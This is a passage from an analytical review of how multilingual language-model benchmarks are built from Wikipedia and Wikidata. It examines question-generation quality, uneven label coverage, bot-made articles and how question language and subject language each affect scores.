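
To check the questions, Smart posted surveys on social media and received 156 responses covering 30 of the 306 languages, about five per language. Each survey had 50 questions, and respondents gave each one star if it didn't sound natural, two if it sounded mostly natural but one part looked wrong, and three if it sounded natural. The average was above two stars in all 30 languages, including Faroese, Udmurt and Bashkir, which each have fewer than a million native speakers.

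This result is weaker than it appears. Respondents were told that it did not matter whether a question was unanswerable, so the survey measures only fluency. The average can also exceed two stars when many questions are faulty. If 43% of the questions earn three stars and the rest earn two, the average is 2.43, even though more than half contain something that looks wrong.

The 43% figure is realistic, because that share of items passed a stricter check in Faroese. Simonsen and colleagues generated the items with GPT-4 Turbo, and a native speaker reviewed 4,130 of them. The reviewer accepted 1,759 unchanged, rejected 1,908 for faults in the question and 222 for faults in the answer, and corrected the other 241. Most of the errors were grammatical. GPT-4 Turbo used the wrong gender, mixed in Icelandic words, and consistently used a word meaning "main city" instead of the Faroese word for "capital".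 Gemini may write better Faroese than GPT-4 Turbo did, but nobody has checked MultiWikiQA in this way.

The evidence is that the share of faulty questions rises as the language gets smaller. This affects comparisons between languages, whereas an equal share would lower all scores together and leave the comparisons roughly intact. In *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?*, Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write questions about everyday life directly in Indonesian and in Sundanese, a regional language with 34 million speakers. In a random sample, 69% of the Indonesian questions were free of errors, compared with 51% of the Sundanese ones. When English questions were adapted into Indonesian and then machine-translated into Sundanese, only 15% were free of errors.

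A model may also write in the wrong language. In *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026), the researchers tried nine models and chose GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, as the best at writing Bavarian. A native speaker who read 100 of its question-answer pairs classified 70% of the questions as Standard German. MultiWikiQA also has a Bavarian set, written by Gemini. If Gemini used Standard German as often, most of the questions in that set would be in German, though the articles are in Bavarian.

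Models may be unreliable checkers, though test makers would like to use them because native speakers are hard to find for hundreds of languages. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared model judges' ratings of the language in generated Bashkir texts with those of native speakers and found a correlation of only 0.16, which was not statistically significant. The judges rated text from GPT-2, a 2019 model, slightly above text from YandexGPT-5-Lite, while native speakers rated YandexGPT's text far higher.

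Other sets have better results on whether their questions can be answered. For *LiveCLKTBench* (2025), a test of whether models carry knowledge from one language to another, three students checked a sample of model-written questions against the source documents. They agreed on nearly all of them, and 95.2% passed. The documents did not support the answer in 3.6% of cases and contradicted it in 1.2%. MultiWikiQA's error rate might be higher, because Gemini rewords its questions and the pipeline never compares the reworded versions with the article.

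Generated questions can also be correct and fluent but too easy. Putri and colleagues had people and GPT-4 Turbo write questions on the same topics, and the models they tested scored higher on GPT-4 Turbo's questions. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) compared two English reading tests with model-generated versions and found the generated versions easier, with one exception. It concluded that generated tests can't reliably replace human-written ones, even for ranking models. Nobody knows how this loss of difficulty varies between languages, which makes their scores hard to compare. A model with poor Sundanese might write only very simple questions in it, which would raise scores, or confusing ones, which would lower them.

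A model may also have an advantage on a test it wrote. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that models did better on tests they had generated, mainly in machine translation, and that the bias was strong enough for each model to rank itself first when it also did the grading. Simonsen and colleagues found no such advantage in Faroese, where GPT-4 Turbo scored significantly higher on questions a person had corrected than on its own originals. None of the six models Smart tested comes from Google, so this bias could not have favored Gemini in the published results, but it could if someone used MultiWikiQA to compare Gemini with its competitors.

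### Hallucination tests built on the same items

A reading test with known answers can also measure how often models make things up. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, used MultiWikiQA to build MultiWikiQHalluA, which covers faithfulness hallucinations, meaning claims that the supplied text does not support. They gave GPT-5-mini the article, the question and the correct answer, and had it rewrite the answer with a plausible error in a fact, date or number and mark the characters it had changed. Most of the errors were meant to be subtle. They produced 5,000 false answers in each of 215 languages. They had planned to cover all 306 languages but ran short of resources.

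Thoresen and Smart then trained small classifiers for 30 European languages on the true and false answers, to label each token as supported or unsupported. The classifiers labeled about 90% of tokens correctly in both Danish and German. The researchers used them to measure how often five open models, in four languages, gave answers with at least one unsupported token.

| Answers with a flagged token | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
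|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

The classifier consistently flags more answers in languages with less training data. But it is itself a model that may be weaker in Icelandic, and Thoresen and Smart warn that it may flag correct text more often in such languages. Software also tends to split Icelandic text into more tokens than English, which gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 5% of correct tokens, independently of one another, the probability that a correct answer of *n* tokens contains at least one flag is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 14% for three tokens and 26% for six. Errors of this size could account for much of the rate of flagged Icelandic answers among the better models. They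 are less likely to explain the gap between Qwen3-0.6B, at 60%, and the larger models, because all five had the same questions and the same classifier.

*When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) describes PsiloQA, a test set in 14 languages. It also starts from questions that software generated from Wikipedia, and it marks the exact words that are wrong in the answers.

### Sets that aim at local knowledge

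MultiWikiQA's questions cover whichever articles a Wikipedia edition contains. Other test makers use Wikipedia to find facts that matter mainly to speakers of one language, and ask closed-book questions about them. These facts are hard to identify automatically.

Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced KoLasSimpleQA in *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering*. The test uses the links between Wikipedia's language editions to identify "language-specific" articles, which have no counterpart in any other language, and "general" articles, which have the most counterparts. It draws on 400 articles of each type in nine languages, including Hungarian, Thai and Arabic. GPT-4o extracted triples from the articles and turned each triple into a question, such as "What is the capital city of the Lombardy region?" It also wrote reversed questions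 ("What Italian region is Milan the capital of?") and English translations. ECLeKTic, another 2025 test, also starts from articles that exist in only one language.

Their quality control was much stricter than MultiWikiQA's. GPT-4o first removed questions that were trivial, subjective, likely to go out of date or open to several answers. Native speakers then answered the remaining questions without seeing the answer key, using a search engine if necessary, and only questions where their answers matched the key were kept. The 7,200 articles yielded 2,147 questions, 1,306 general and 841 specific.

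This score is also called an F-score, but it differs from the word-overlap measure. It combines the share of all questions that the model gets right with the share of attempted questions that it gets right, so a wrong answer lowers the score more than declining to answer does. A model that attempts 80 of 100 questions and gets 60 right has shares of 60% and 75%, and scores 66.7%.

GPT-4o averaged 90.2% on the general questions and 37.6% on the specific ones. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 91.3% and 30.8%. Translating the questions into English beforehand raised most models' scores on the general questions but usually lowered them on the specific ones, which suggests that models retrieve local facts more easily in the language they learned them in.

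The drop of more than 50 points reflects obscurity as well as locality, because a subject with an article in only one language is usually obscure. One of the specific questions is where a man named Josef Köferl was born, which most Czech speakers presumably could not answer either. The rule also excludes the best-known local subjects, such as goulash, which can't count as specifically Hungarian because it has articles in many languages. The general questions, by contrast, are about the most widely covered subjects. Separating the two effects would require comparing obscure local subjects with equally obscure foreign ones.

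GPT-4o also had an advantage in this test because it wrote the questions, filtered them and judged the answers. It came first on the specific questions by nearly seven points. The human check makes serious errors in the answer key unlikely, but it doesn't remove a bias towards facts that GPT-4o can easily extract and ask about. Each language also has few specific questions. Russian has 57, so GPT-4o's score of 24.0% there has a standard error of nearly six points.

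Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, collected articles using the categories that Wikipedia's editors assign to them. A program started from categories such as "Cultura de Chile" and gathered all the articles in them and in their subcategories. A sociologist removed irrelevant categories, such as one for the Spanish language in general, which left 154,000 articles. The researchers then labeled 500 articles by hand for cultural relevance and trained a classifier on them to filter the rest. They used Wikidata's entity types to sort the articles into groups such as food, dialect and religious celebrations.

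gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, wrote a question, an answer and wrong options for each article. It used a definition of culture that the sociologist had chosen after comparing the questions that several definitions produced. The resulting test set, LatamQA, has 23,499 multiple-choice questions on 20 Latin American countries, in Spanish or Portuguese with machine translations into English. The researchers checked 100 answers against the articles and found none that gpt-oss-120b had invented. This check does not catch every fault. For example, one of their published examples begins "According to the article", although the model under test does not see an article.

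All ten models scored higher on the Spanish questions in Spanish than in English translation. Mistral Large, the best model, scored 85.4% in Spanish and 81.8% in English. Karmim and colleagues conclude that models do better on questions about a culture when asked in its language, but the Portuguese results are less clear, since four of the ten models did better in English. Machine translation may also have damaged some of the English questions, which would exaggerate the advantage of using the original language.

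The researchers also made a set of questions about Spain in a similar way, and nine of the ten models scored between 2 and 10 points higher on it than on the Latin American questions. They interpret this as better knowledge of Spanish than of Latin American culture. They may be right, but the Spanish articles may also have produced easier questions. The tenth model, LatamGPT, which its developers trained on a large amount of Latin American text, scored 48.3% on the Latin American questions and 37.8% on those about Spain. It answered in the required multiple-choice form only 73% of the time, so its low scores partly reflect trouble with the format. MultiLoKo, a 2025 set that also aims to test local knowledge, uses questions that people wrote by hand from Wikipedia pages.

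## Audits of the sources: uneven coverage and what it does to the sample

Recall tests depend on the facts and names that volunteers enter in Wikidata, and generated reading tests depend on the Wikipedia articles that volunteers write. Several research groups have measured how much of this material each language has and how good it is, without testing any models.

### How many entities have a name

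Conia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Coverage and Precision of Textual Information in Multilingual Knowledge Graphs*, compared Wikidata's English names and descriptions with those in nine other languages. They counted only entities whose Wikipedia article had at least 100 views in some language between May 2022 and April 2023, which excludes the many entries that few people read. Even for the most viewed tenth of these entities, the gap to English ranged from 20% to 60% for names and from 30% to 80% for descriptions. The gap was also large in German, Spanish and French, which have many editors. Fewer than 15% of the least viewed entities had a name in Japanese or Chinese.

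The newest counts come from Kronk's *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026). On 6 August 2026, she downloaded the entries of 6.5 million people and counted the languages in which each had a label, a one-line description and at least one alias.

| Share of people with | Label | Description | Alias |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 88.1% | 42.3% |
| German | 68.2% | 44.5% | 18.4% |
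| French | 62.5% | 39.2% | not reported |
| Spanish | 54.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Mandarin | 41.5% | 19.8% | 8.2% |
| Hindi | 18.2% | 8.4% | not reported |
| Swahili | 5.1% | 1.8% | not reported |

The 100% for English looks too high. Sälevä and Lignos (2024) counted 10 million people two years earlier in *ParaNames 1.0*, a collection of names taken from Wikidata, so Kronk's query seems to have missed at least a third of them. If it missed everyone without an English label, that would explain the 100%. The other rows would then describe only people with an English label, and someone with only a Hindi label would be left out.

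Parallel items need a label in every language of the test, so coverage shrinks with each added language. On Kronk's figures, a test of the same people in all seven languages could use at most 5.1% of the people counted, or about 330,000, because only that share has a Swahili label. If editors chose at random whom to label, only about 0.09%, or some 5,800 people, would have labels in all seven languages. The true number is somewhere between the two, presumably nearer 330,000, because editors in different languages tend to label the same famous people.

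Facts are missing as well as names. Kronk found no birthplace for 64% of the people and no citizenship for 62%. Western Europe and North America, with 14% of the world's population, accounted for about 53% of the citizenship statements. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on gaps in Wikidata, cites an analysis in which Western artists typically had four times as many statements as non-Western artists, and Western artworks nine times as many as non-Western artworks. This is consistent with the shortage of Arab triples that Keleg and Magdy found when they built DLAMA.

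### Copied, misspelt and mismatched labels

Conia and colleagues also had people check Wikidata's existing names. They drew 1,000 entities from the most viewed 10% in each of ten languages, including English. Graders spent more than 2,500 hours judging the names and aliases and adding valid ones that were missing. They rejected 20% of the 23,495 names Wikidata had for these entities and found that it lacked about 40% of the valid ones.

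The error rate ranged from 10% of names in English (219 of 2,090) to 32% in Chinese (830 of 2,569). In Spanish, for example, Wikidata called the French footballer Olivier Giroud "Oliver". Suppose a test accepts one name per answer, requires an exact match, and uses names with these error rates. A model that knew every answer and spelled it correctly would score 90% in English and 68% in Chinese. The real loss is probably much smaller, because a careful answer key lists several names and a lenient scoring program can overlook some slight errors. How much smaller depends on what a particular model writes, which the graders' counts don't measure.

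In languages with few editors, many Wikidata labels are identical to the English ones. In *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages*, Lignos, Holley and colleagues (2022) found 539 labels in all of Wikidata for Tigrinya, which has over 9 million speakers and uses the Ge'ez script. Only 269 of them were in Ge'ez, and nearly half of the 539 were identical to the English label. In Inuktitut, a language of the Canadian Arctic, only 429 of 25,222 labels were in the official syllabic script, and 97% were identical to the English. Lignos and colleagues suspect that bots copied the English labels.

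Copied labels can raise or lower a score. If the Tigrinya labels for Marie Curie and Warsaw are "Marie Curie" and "Warsaw", the Tigrinya item is partly in English, and a model may get it right with little knowledge of Tigrinya. Lignos and colleagues warn that tests built on such data can look easier than they should. But a model that answers correctly in Ge'ez script would be marked wrong because its answer doesn't match the key.

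Software can remove names in the wrong script. For the first version of *ParaNames*, Sälevä and Lignos (2022) listed the scripts in which each language is normally written and dropped every name that was mostly in another. They had found that about 8.9% of the Greek labels for organisations were in Latin letters. This filter cannot detect names copied between languages that share an alphabet. Asturian, which has at most 450,000 speakers in Spain, had over 5 million labels, more than any language except English, Dutch and Spanish, and 97% of them matched the English exactly. In Spanish, 93.5% also matched, because most names of people are the same in both languages. A program therefore cannot tell from the label alone whether an Asturian speaker chose it or a bot copied it from English.

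A correct label can still be only one of several spellings in use. Wikidata allows one label per language code, and Bosnian has a single code although people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic, so the other spelling has to go among the aliases. Sälevä and Lignos left aliases out of their collection because many are not translations of the name. Donald Trump's aliases, for example, include John Barron, a pseudonym he once used. Test makers have less reason to exclude aliases from an answer key, because a model that gives an odd alias of the right person has still identified that person.

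Main labels also differ in how much information they contain. The Russian label for the boxer Wang Lina includes the Russian word for "boxer" in brackets, whereas the Spanish one is just her name. *Statistical and Neural Methods for Cross-lingual Entity Label Mapping in Knowledge Graphs* (Amaral, Pinnis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the American wrestler and politician whose English label is "Kane" and whose French label is "Glenn Jacobs". Software generates "Where was Kane born?" and "Où est né Glenn Jacobs ?" from the same triple, but the English question is more ambiguous.

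To measure such mismatches, Amaral and colleagues took entities with many names in ten languages and marked by hand which pairs of names carried the same information. "Bahrain" in Swedish matches "Bahrain" in English, but not "Kingdom of Bahrain". They then tested ways of finding the matches automatically. Random pairing was right in 65.6% of cases, and pairing the main labels in 77.6%. The best method, which compares a language model's numerical representations of whole names, was right in 88.2%. These figures overstate the error rate in ordinary test sets, because the researchers removed the trivial cases and half of the entities with identical names. The entities were also unusual, since only 33,000 of the 21.6 million extracted, or 0.16%, had enough labels and aliases to qualify.

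### What small Wikipedia editions contain

Tests written from articles depend on the articles being worth asking about. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) ran every edition except the English one through filters that developers normally apply to web text. One removes characters from scripts that the language doesn't use, and another removes articles with identical text. A third removes near-duplicates by applying the overlap formula from recall tests to the pieces of text in two articles and discarding one article if the result is more than 85%.

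The filters removed 29% of the articles and 12% of the characters. Almost all of the removed articles were near-duplicates. In the Yoruba edition, the filter for identical text alone removed nearly 60% of the 33,819 articles, and many of those it removed contained only the Yoruba word for "reference". In Dagbani, a language of Ghana, 48 places had the same article.

Bots explain much of this unevenness. Tatariya and colleagues used an earlier estimate that bots had created 99% of the articles in Cebuano, 90% in Waray and 68% in Swedish. Pew Research Center's *English is the most common language on Wikipedia* lists 6.1 million articles in the Cebuano edition in January 2025, compared with 3.0 million in the German edition. The Cebuano edition has about 245 active users.

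A near-duplicate can still be a good article. The filters removed articles in Pangasinan, another Philippine language, that share their wording but give the area and population of different regions. A model could write correct questions from them, but the questions would all be alike, and a test made of them would measure one narrow skill repeatedly. To check that they had removed little of value, Tatariya and colleagues trained small models for 50 languages on the full and the filtered text. Most scores on a topic-sorting test differed by less than five points. Models trained on random selections of articles the same size as the filtered sets did worse.

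Small editions can also be good. Tatariya and colleagues sorted the editions into four tiers by how much text survived filtering, and 113 of the languages with the fewest resources were in the top tier. Arabic, which has far more resources, was in the second.

Bot-made articles also affect tests that don't use article text, because they add sitelinks and so make an entity look better known than it is. A small lake with articles in Cebuano, Waray and Swedish has three sitelinks even if bots wrote all three articles.

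Machine translation is harder to detect than a bot's template. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026), which compares how editions treat the same topics, includes an audit of 889 articles. The audit flagged an article if an editor had created it with Wikipedia's translation tool, if the creator's username ended in "bot", or if such accounts made up more than half of its recent editors. The share flagged was 13.3% overall, 41.5% in Swahili (44 of 106 articles), 15% in Hindi and at most 7% in most European editions. This method misses text translated elsewhere and pasted in, and it wrongly flags translations that a person then corrected with care. Removing the flagged articles hardly changed the measured difference in how editions treat religion, so they were not the reason for it.

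Journalists have collected higher estimates. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (MIT Technology Review, September 2025) reports that volunteers on four African-language editions put the share of uncorrected machine translations at 40% to 60%. These figures are impressions, though from people who read the language. The magazine also audited the Inuktitut edition and found machine-translated portions in more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences. Newer AI systems also produce faulty translations. *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes a 404 Media report that editors had restricted paid contributors after finding invented claims in their AI translations.

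Greenlandic is the extreme case. On 12 September 2025 a member of Wikimedia's Language Committee announced, in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, that the committee had accepted a proposal to close the edition. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible, and machine translators had often produced nonsense. A test set generated from an older copy of Wikipedia could still include the edition, and a low score on it would be weak evidence of how well a model reads Greenlandic.

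Editions also disagree or leave different things out. *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (2025) compares the main tables of nine articles, mostly on geography, in five languages and finds missing or incomplete data in 184 of 805 columns (22.9%). A fact in one edition may therefore be absent from another, even where the two don't contradict each other. Editions also cite different sources. *Cross-language differences in scholarly citation across 36 multilingual Wikipedias* (Taylor, 2026) finds that, of some 5.4 million research publications cited in total, 2.3 million are cited only in the 35 non-English editions.

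Disagreement between language editions matters most in closed-book tests and does little harm in open-book ones. If the German and English articles give different heights for a mountain, a model that learned the German figure will fail a closed-book item whose answer key uses the English one, whatever language the question is in.

### How missing labels select famous subjects

Gaps in coverage matter more because they aren't random. Famous people have labels in many languages and obscure people in few, so a rule that requires a label also selects for fame. *A Wikidata-Based Framework to Measure Cross-Lingual Bias in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Iferroudjene, Poggel and colleagues, 2026) gives counts that let readers see how such a rule affects WILA-PopQA, a test in nine languages.

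The researchers collected dead politicians, writers, actors and other creators from a 2023 copy of Wikidata. They assigned each person to a language using the property for languages spoken or written, and kept those with at least nine sitelinks. They called a person complete if the answers to all the planned questions, such as birthplace, occupation and citizenship, had labels in all nine languages. Where a property had several values, one fully labelled value was enough.

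| Subject language | People | Birthplace labelled in all nine | Complete | Share complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14,376 | 8,581 | 6,075 | 42% |
| French | 4,747 | 2,390 | 1,503 | 32% |
| German | 4,577 | 2,395 | 1,549 | 34% |
| Russian | 2,242 | 1,297 | 1,106 | 49% |
| Italian | 1,640 | 1,068 | 689 | 42% |
| Arabic | 853 | 607 | 514 | 60% |
| Polish | 847 | 444 | 345 | 41% |
| Chinese | 632 | 326 | 267 | 42% |
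| Hindi | 501 | 296 | 275 | 55% |

Most exclusions were due to birthplaces that lacked a label in at least one of the nine languages. All or nearly all of the people had an occupation labelled in all nine, but only half of the French speakers had a birthplace labelled in all nine. The set therefore keeps a writer born in Paris but drops one born in a village without a Hindi label.

Surprisingly, the rule removed a larger share of the French and German speakers than of the Arabic and Hindi ones. This may be because Wikidata has many moderately known French and German people, whereas the few Hindi speakers who pass the earlier filters are already prominent. The groups are also uneven because of what editors choose to record. In Kronk's data, Czech accounts for over 7% of the statements about the languages people use, and Hindi for 0.17%. Iferroudjene and colleagues found strong differences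 in popularity between the groups of people with complete records, so they matched the groups by number of sitelinks before testing any model.

A constructed example shows how much uneven coverage can affect scores. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of questions about famous people and 40% of questions about obscure people, in both English and Swahili. Wikidata has English labels for 500 famous and 500 obscure people, but Swahili labels for only 450 of the famous and 50 of the obscure. If each test asks one question about each person with a label in its language, the model would score 60% in English and 76% in Swahili.

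- In English, the model gets 400 + 200 = 600 of 1,000 items right, or 60%.
- In Swahili, it gets 360 + 20 = 380 of 500 right, or 76%.

Swahili comes out 16 points ahead, although the model is equally capable in both languages. In general, if a share *f* of the items concerns famous subjects, and the model's accuracy is F on those and O on the obscure ones,

score = *f* × F + (1 − *f*) × O

gap between two samples = (*f*₁ − *f*₂) × (F − O)

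Here that is (0.9 − 0.5) × (80 − 40) = 16 points.

The usual fix is to keep only the people with labels in both languages, which makes the items parallel. Both scores are then 76%, and the false gap disappears. But the English score has risen by 16 points without any change in the model, so 76% overstates the model's general knowledge of people.

Using only parallel items can also hide a real gap between languages. If the model in the example instead had an accuracy on obscure people of 40% in English and only 20% in Swahili, it would score 60% in English and 50% in Swahili on all 1,000 people, with correct Swahili labels added for everyone. On the 500 people with labels in both languages, it would score 76% and 74%. The filter shrinks the gap from 10 points to 2 because it removes most of the questions on which the languages differ. Requiring labels in more languages makes this worse. BMLAMA's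 53-language version has fewer than half as many questions as its 17-language version, and the discarded questions were probably about less famous subjects.

When an item has no label in a given language, some test makers use the English label instead of dropping the item. Iferroudjene and colleagues object that this mixes the effect of the question's language with the effect of missing labels, much as the copied Tigrinya names do.

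An audit can estimate *f*, the make-up of the sample, and so identify a possible bias before anyone runs a model, but it can't measure F − O, which depends on the model. A stronger model that scores 98% on famous people and 93% on obscure ones in both languages would show a false gap of only 0.4 × 5 = 2 points on the same two unmatched samples. To correct a published gap, a reader would need the model's scores broken down by popularity in each language.

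## Experiments that vary the question's language and the subject separately

Suppose a model answers 70% of English questions about English-speaking writers correctly, but only 50% of Arabic questions about Arabic-speaking ones. Even if the two groups of writers are equally famous, the gap could come from the language of the question or from the people it is about. To separate the two, researchers ask every question in every language, so the model also gets Arabic questions about English-speaking writers and English questions about Arabic-speaking ones.

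### How to read a crossed grid

The scores form a grid with the subject language in the rows and the question language in the columns. The figures in this one are invented:

| | Questions in English | Questions in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| English-speaking subjects | 70% | 50% |
| Arabic-speaking subjects | 60% | 50% |

The Arabic column averages 15 points lower than the English one. A low column means that the model does worse when asked in that language, whoever the question is about. This may be because the model is less capable in Arabic, or because of how the Arabic questions are worded and marked. The Arabic row averages 5 points lower than the English one. A low row means that the facts are harder in every question language, perhaps because fewer texts mention them.

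The cells on the diagonal, where the two languages match, can also be higher than their rows and columns would lead one to expect. Here matching adds 5 points. Without it the four scores would be 65%, 50%, 60% and 45%, and a switch to Arabic would cost the model the same 15 points in both rows. For two languages,

matching bonus = (sum of the matched scores − sum of the unmatched scores) / 2

which is (120 − 110)/2 = 5. The model may have learned about Arabic speakers mainly from Arabic text and recall it more easily in Arabic. Or an Arabic question may push it towards an Arab answer, which is more often right when the subject is Arab.

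Even with a matching bonus, the subject's own language may not be the best one to ask in. In the example, questions about Arabic speakers score 60% in English and 50% in Arabic, because the difference between the columns is larger than the bonus.

Eta squared (η²) measures how much of the variation in the grid each factor explains. For the question language,

η² = Σ (column mean − overall mean)² / Σ (score − overall mean)²

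where both sums run over all the cells. The overall mean is 57.5% and the column means are 65% and 50%, so the numerator is 4 × 7.5² = 225. The denominator is 275, which gives an η² of 0.82. The subject language gets 0.09 by the same method with row means, and the remaining 0.09 comes from the matching bonus. In a real grid the remainder also contains noise. Eta squared is a share and not a size, so a factor can explain nearly all the variation in a grid whose scores hardly vary.

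### The nine-by-nine grids of WILA-PopQA

Iferroudjene and colleagues filled such grids with WILA-PopQA, whose missing labels the previous section described. To make the people equally well known across languages, they sorted those with complete records into bins five sitelinks wide. From each bin, they drew the same number of people for every language, set by the language with the fewest. They drew 96 people per language from the bin for 10 to 14 sitelinks and one per language from the bin for 65 to 69. The final set has 231 people for each of the nine languages, 2,079 in all, and 72% of them have fewer than 20 sitelinks.

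Native speakers translated the English questions about four properties: date of birth, place of birth, country of citizenship and occupation. Twelve open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters then answered each question once in each language. The researchers averaged the scores over the models and calculated η² for each property.

| η² | Question language | Subject language | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
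| Occupation | 0.911 | 0.055 | 0.035 |
| Place of birth | 0.627 | 0.268 | 0.105 |
| Country of citizenship | 0.415 | 0.506 | 0.079 |
| Date of birth | 0.275 | 0.453 | 0.272 |

Iferroudjene and colleagues conclude that the question language is the main source of variation. Their figures support this for occupation and place of birth, but the subject language explains more of the variation in the other two properties. The dates of birth are also of little use for comparing languages, because only 1.0% of the answers gave the exact date and 90.6% earned no credit. The median wrong date was 37 years off.

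Every model scored lowest on questions asked in Arabic, for every property. English and German questions got the best results on citizenship, and Italian questions did on place of birth, whichever language the subjects spoke. Questions about Arabic speakers had the lowest scores. Questions about Hindi speakers had the highest scores on citizenship, and questions about Chinese speakers had the highest on place of birth.

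*Multi-FAct* (2024) also found that models did better on North America and Europe whichever language they wrote in. It had them write biographies, translated these into English and checked them against the English Wikipedia. But the English Wikipedia probably covers those regions best, which would make correct statements about them easier to confirm.

Iferroudjene and colleagues report that the matched cell was not the highest in its row for any property, though they describe one matched cell, Chinese questions about Chinese speakers' dates of birth, as notably high. They take this as evidence that asking in the subject's own language doesn't reliably help. This is sound practical advice, especially for questions about Arabic speakers, which got much better answers in English and German than in Arabic. But a matching bonus can exist without making any matched cell the highest in its row,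 as the invented grid shows.

Eta squared can't rule out a bonus either, because the bonus ends up in the remainder. In a nine-by-nine grid, a bonus of *b* points on each matched cell adds 8*b*² to the remaining sum of squares. (Subtracting the row and column means leaves 8/9 of the bonus in each of the nine matched cells and −1/9 of it in each of the other 72, and 9 × (8/9)² + 72 × (1/9)² = 8.) For place of birth, the remainder is 10.5% of the total, so the bonus could be at most about as large as the standard deviation of the 81 scores. It is probably smaller, since the remainder contains other irregularities. Anyone with the 81 scores could estimate it directly.

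### Whether the columns measure the models

A difference in scores between question languages shows a difference in capability only if the questions are worded and the answers marked equally fairly in every language. In WILA-PopQA, wording and marking were not quite the same across languages, and the largest difference in scores is on the property where their fairness is hardest to check.

For occupation, Iferroudjene and colleagues used BLEURT, a trained model that rates how close two texts are in meaning, to compare each answer with Wikidata's labels in the question's language. BLEURT's developers built it for English and later released multilingual versions, and the researchers don't say which version they used. An English-only version would give nearly arbitrary ratings to Arabic or Hindi, and even a multilingual one may rate equally good answers differently across languages. The researchers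 report no comparison with human ratings, so it is unclear whether BLEURT is reliable in these nine languages, or how much the 0.911 for occupation reflects the models' performance rather than BLEURT's. Their program also keeps only the best match between any listed answer and any correct one, so a question language that elicits longer lists would score higher.

For the other answers, software converted countries and places into English through Wikidata, and DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, handled the cases the software couldn't resolve. For place of birth, an answer in the right country but the wrong town earned 0.8 points out of 1. People checked 198 of DeepSeek-V3's decisions and agreed with 91.4% of them. They checked only 22 decisions per language, too few to show whether the model judged more harshly in some languages than others.

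The partial credit may also explain why Italian did so well. The English instruction asks for the name of the city, but the Italian one asks for the person's *paese* of birth, a word that can mean either a small town or a country. A model that doesn't know the town could answer "Polonia" and get 0.8 points. The published Chinese prompt asks for answers in traditional characters, though most Chinese text online uses simplified ones.

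If Wikidata had no label for a person in the question's language, the software inserted the English label, a practice that Iferroudjene and colleagues object to in other test sets. The rule requiring labels in all nine languages applies to the answers but not to the person's name, so some Hindi questions may contain a name in Latin letters. The paper does not report how many.

The rows are also imprecise, because they group people by the property for languages spoken or written, which links a person only loosely to a language. Iferroudjene and colleagues chose it because it appears in 3.4 million entries, compared with about 370,000 for native language. One of the ten most common occupations in the Chinese group is sinologist, a scholar of China who is often a foreigner. If a German scholar of Chinese poetry counts as a Chinese subject, a Chinese question about him isn't really a match, and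 any benefit from matching the question's language to the subject will look smaller than it is.

These faults don't explain all the variation between question languages, because every model faced the same questions and marking, yet some models' scores varied much more than others'. On place of birth, Qwen3-14B averaged 0.701 with a standard deviation of 0.062 across the nine question languages, while Moonlight-16B averaged 0.447 with a standard deviation of 0.198. Better models generally varied less, so the question language probably matters less for the strongest systems of late 2026 than for these 12 models.

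### Facts that only one Wikipedia covers

The people in WILA-PopQA have articles in at least nine Wikipedia editions, so a model's training data probably covers most of them in several languages. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) instead uses subjects that have an article in only one of its 12 languages, which include Hebrew, Hindi, Indonesian and Korean. It samples 100 such articles from each language's Wikipedia, each with at least 100 views in 2023, which excludes the least-read pages.

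Gemini wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each article. Annotators discarded questions that weren't of local interest and added any context a foreign reader would need, so that "Survivor" in a Hebrew question became the Israeli version of the show. Software translated the remaining 384 questions into the other 11 languages, and a second group of annotators corrected the translations. A question of local interest might be, for example, who usually dubs Brad Pitt into German. German speakers can easily look up the answer (Tobias Meister), but few texts in other languages mention it.

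The source language is the one whose Wikipedia has the article, and the target language is the one in which the model gets the question. Goldman and colleagues define two scores:

overall success = questions right in both source and target / all questions

transfer = questions right in both source and target / questions right in the source

The last column shows the share of questions that the model got right in the source language, calculated by dividing overall success by transfer.

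| Model | Overall success | Transfer | Right in the source language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.6% | 62.3% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% | 22% |
| Mistral Nemo | 7.1% | 38.9% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8% | 23.5% | 12% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6% | 17.2% | 9% |

The transfer scores are a little too high. The test's 4,608 examples include each question in its own source language, where transfer is 100% by definition. If the average includes those examples, transfer to the other 11 languages is about 62% for Gemini 2.0 Pro and 10% for Olmo 2.

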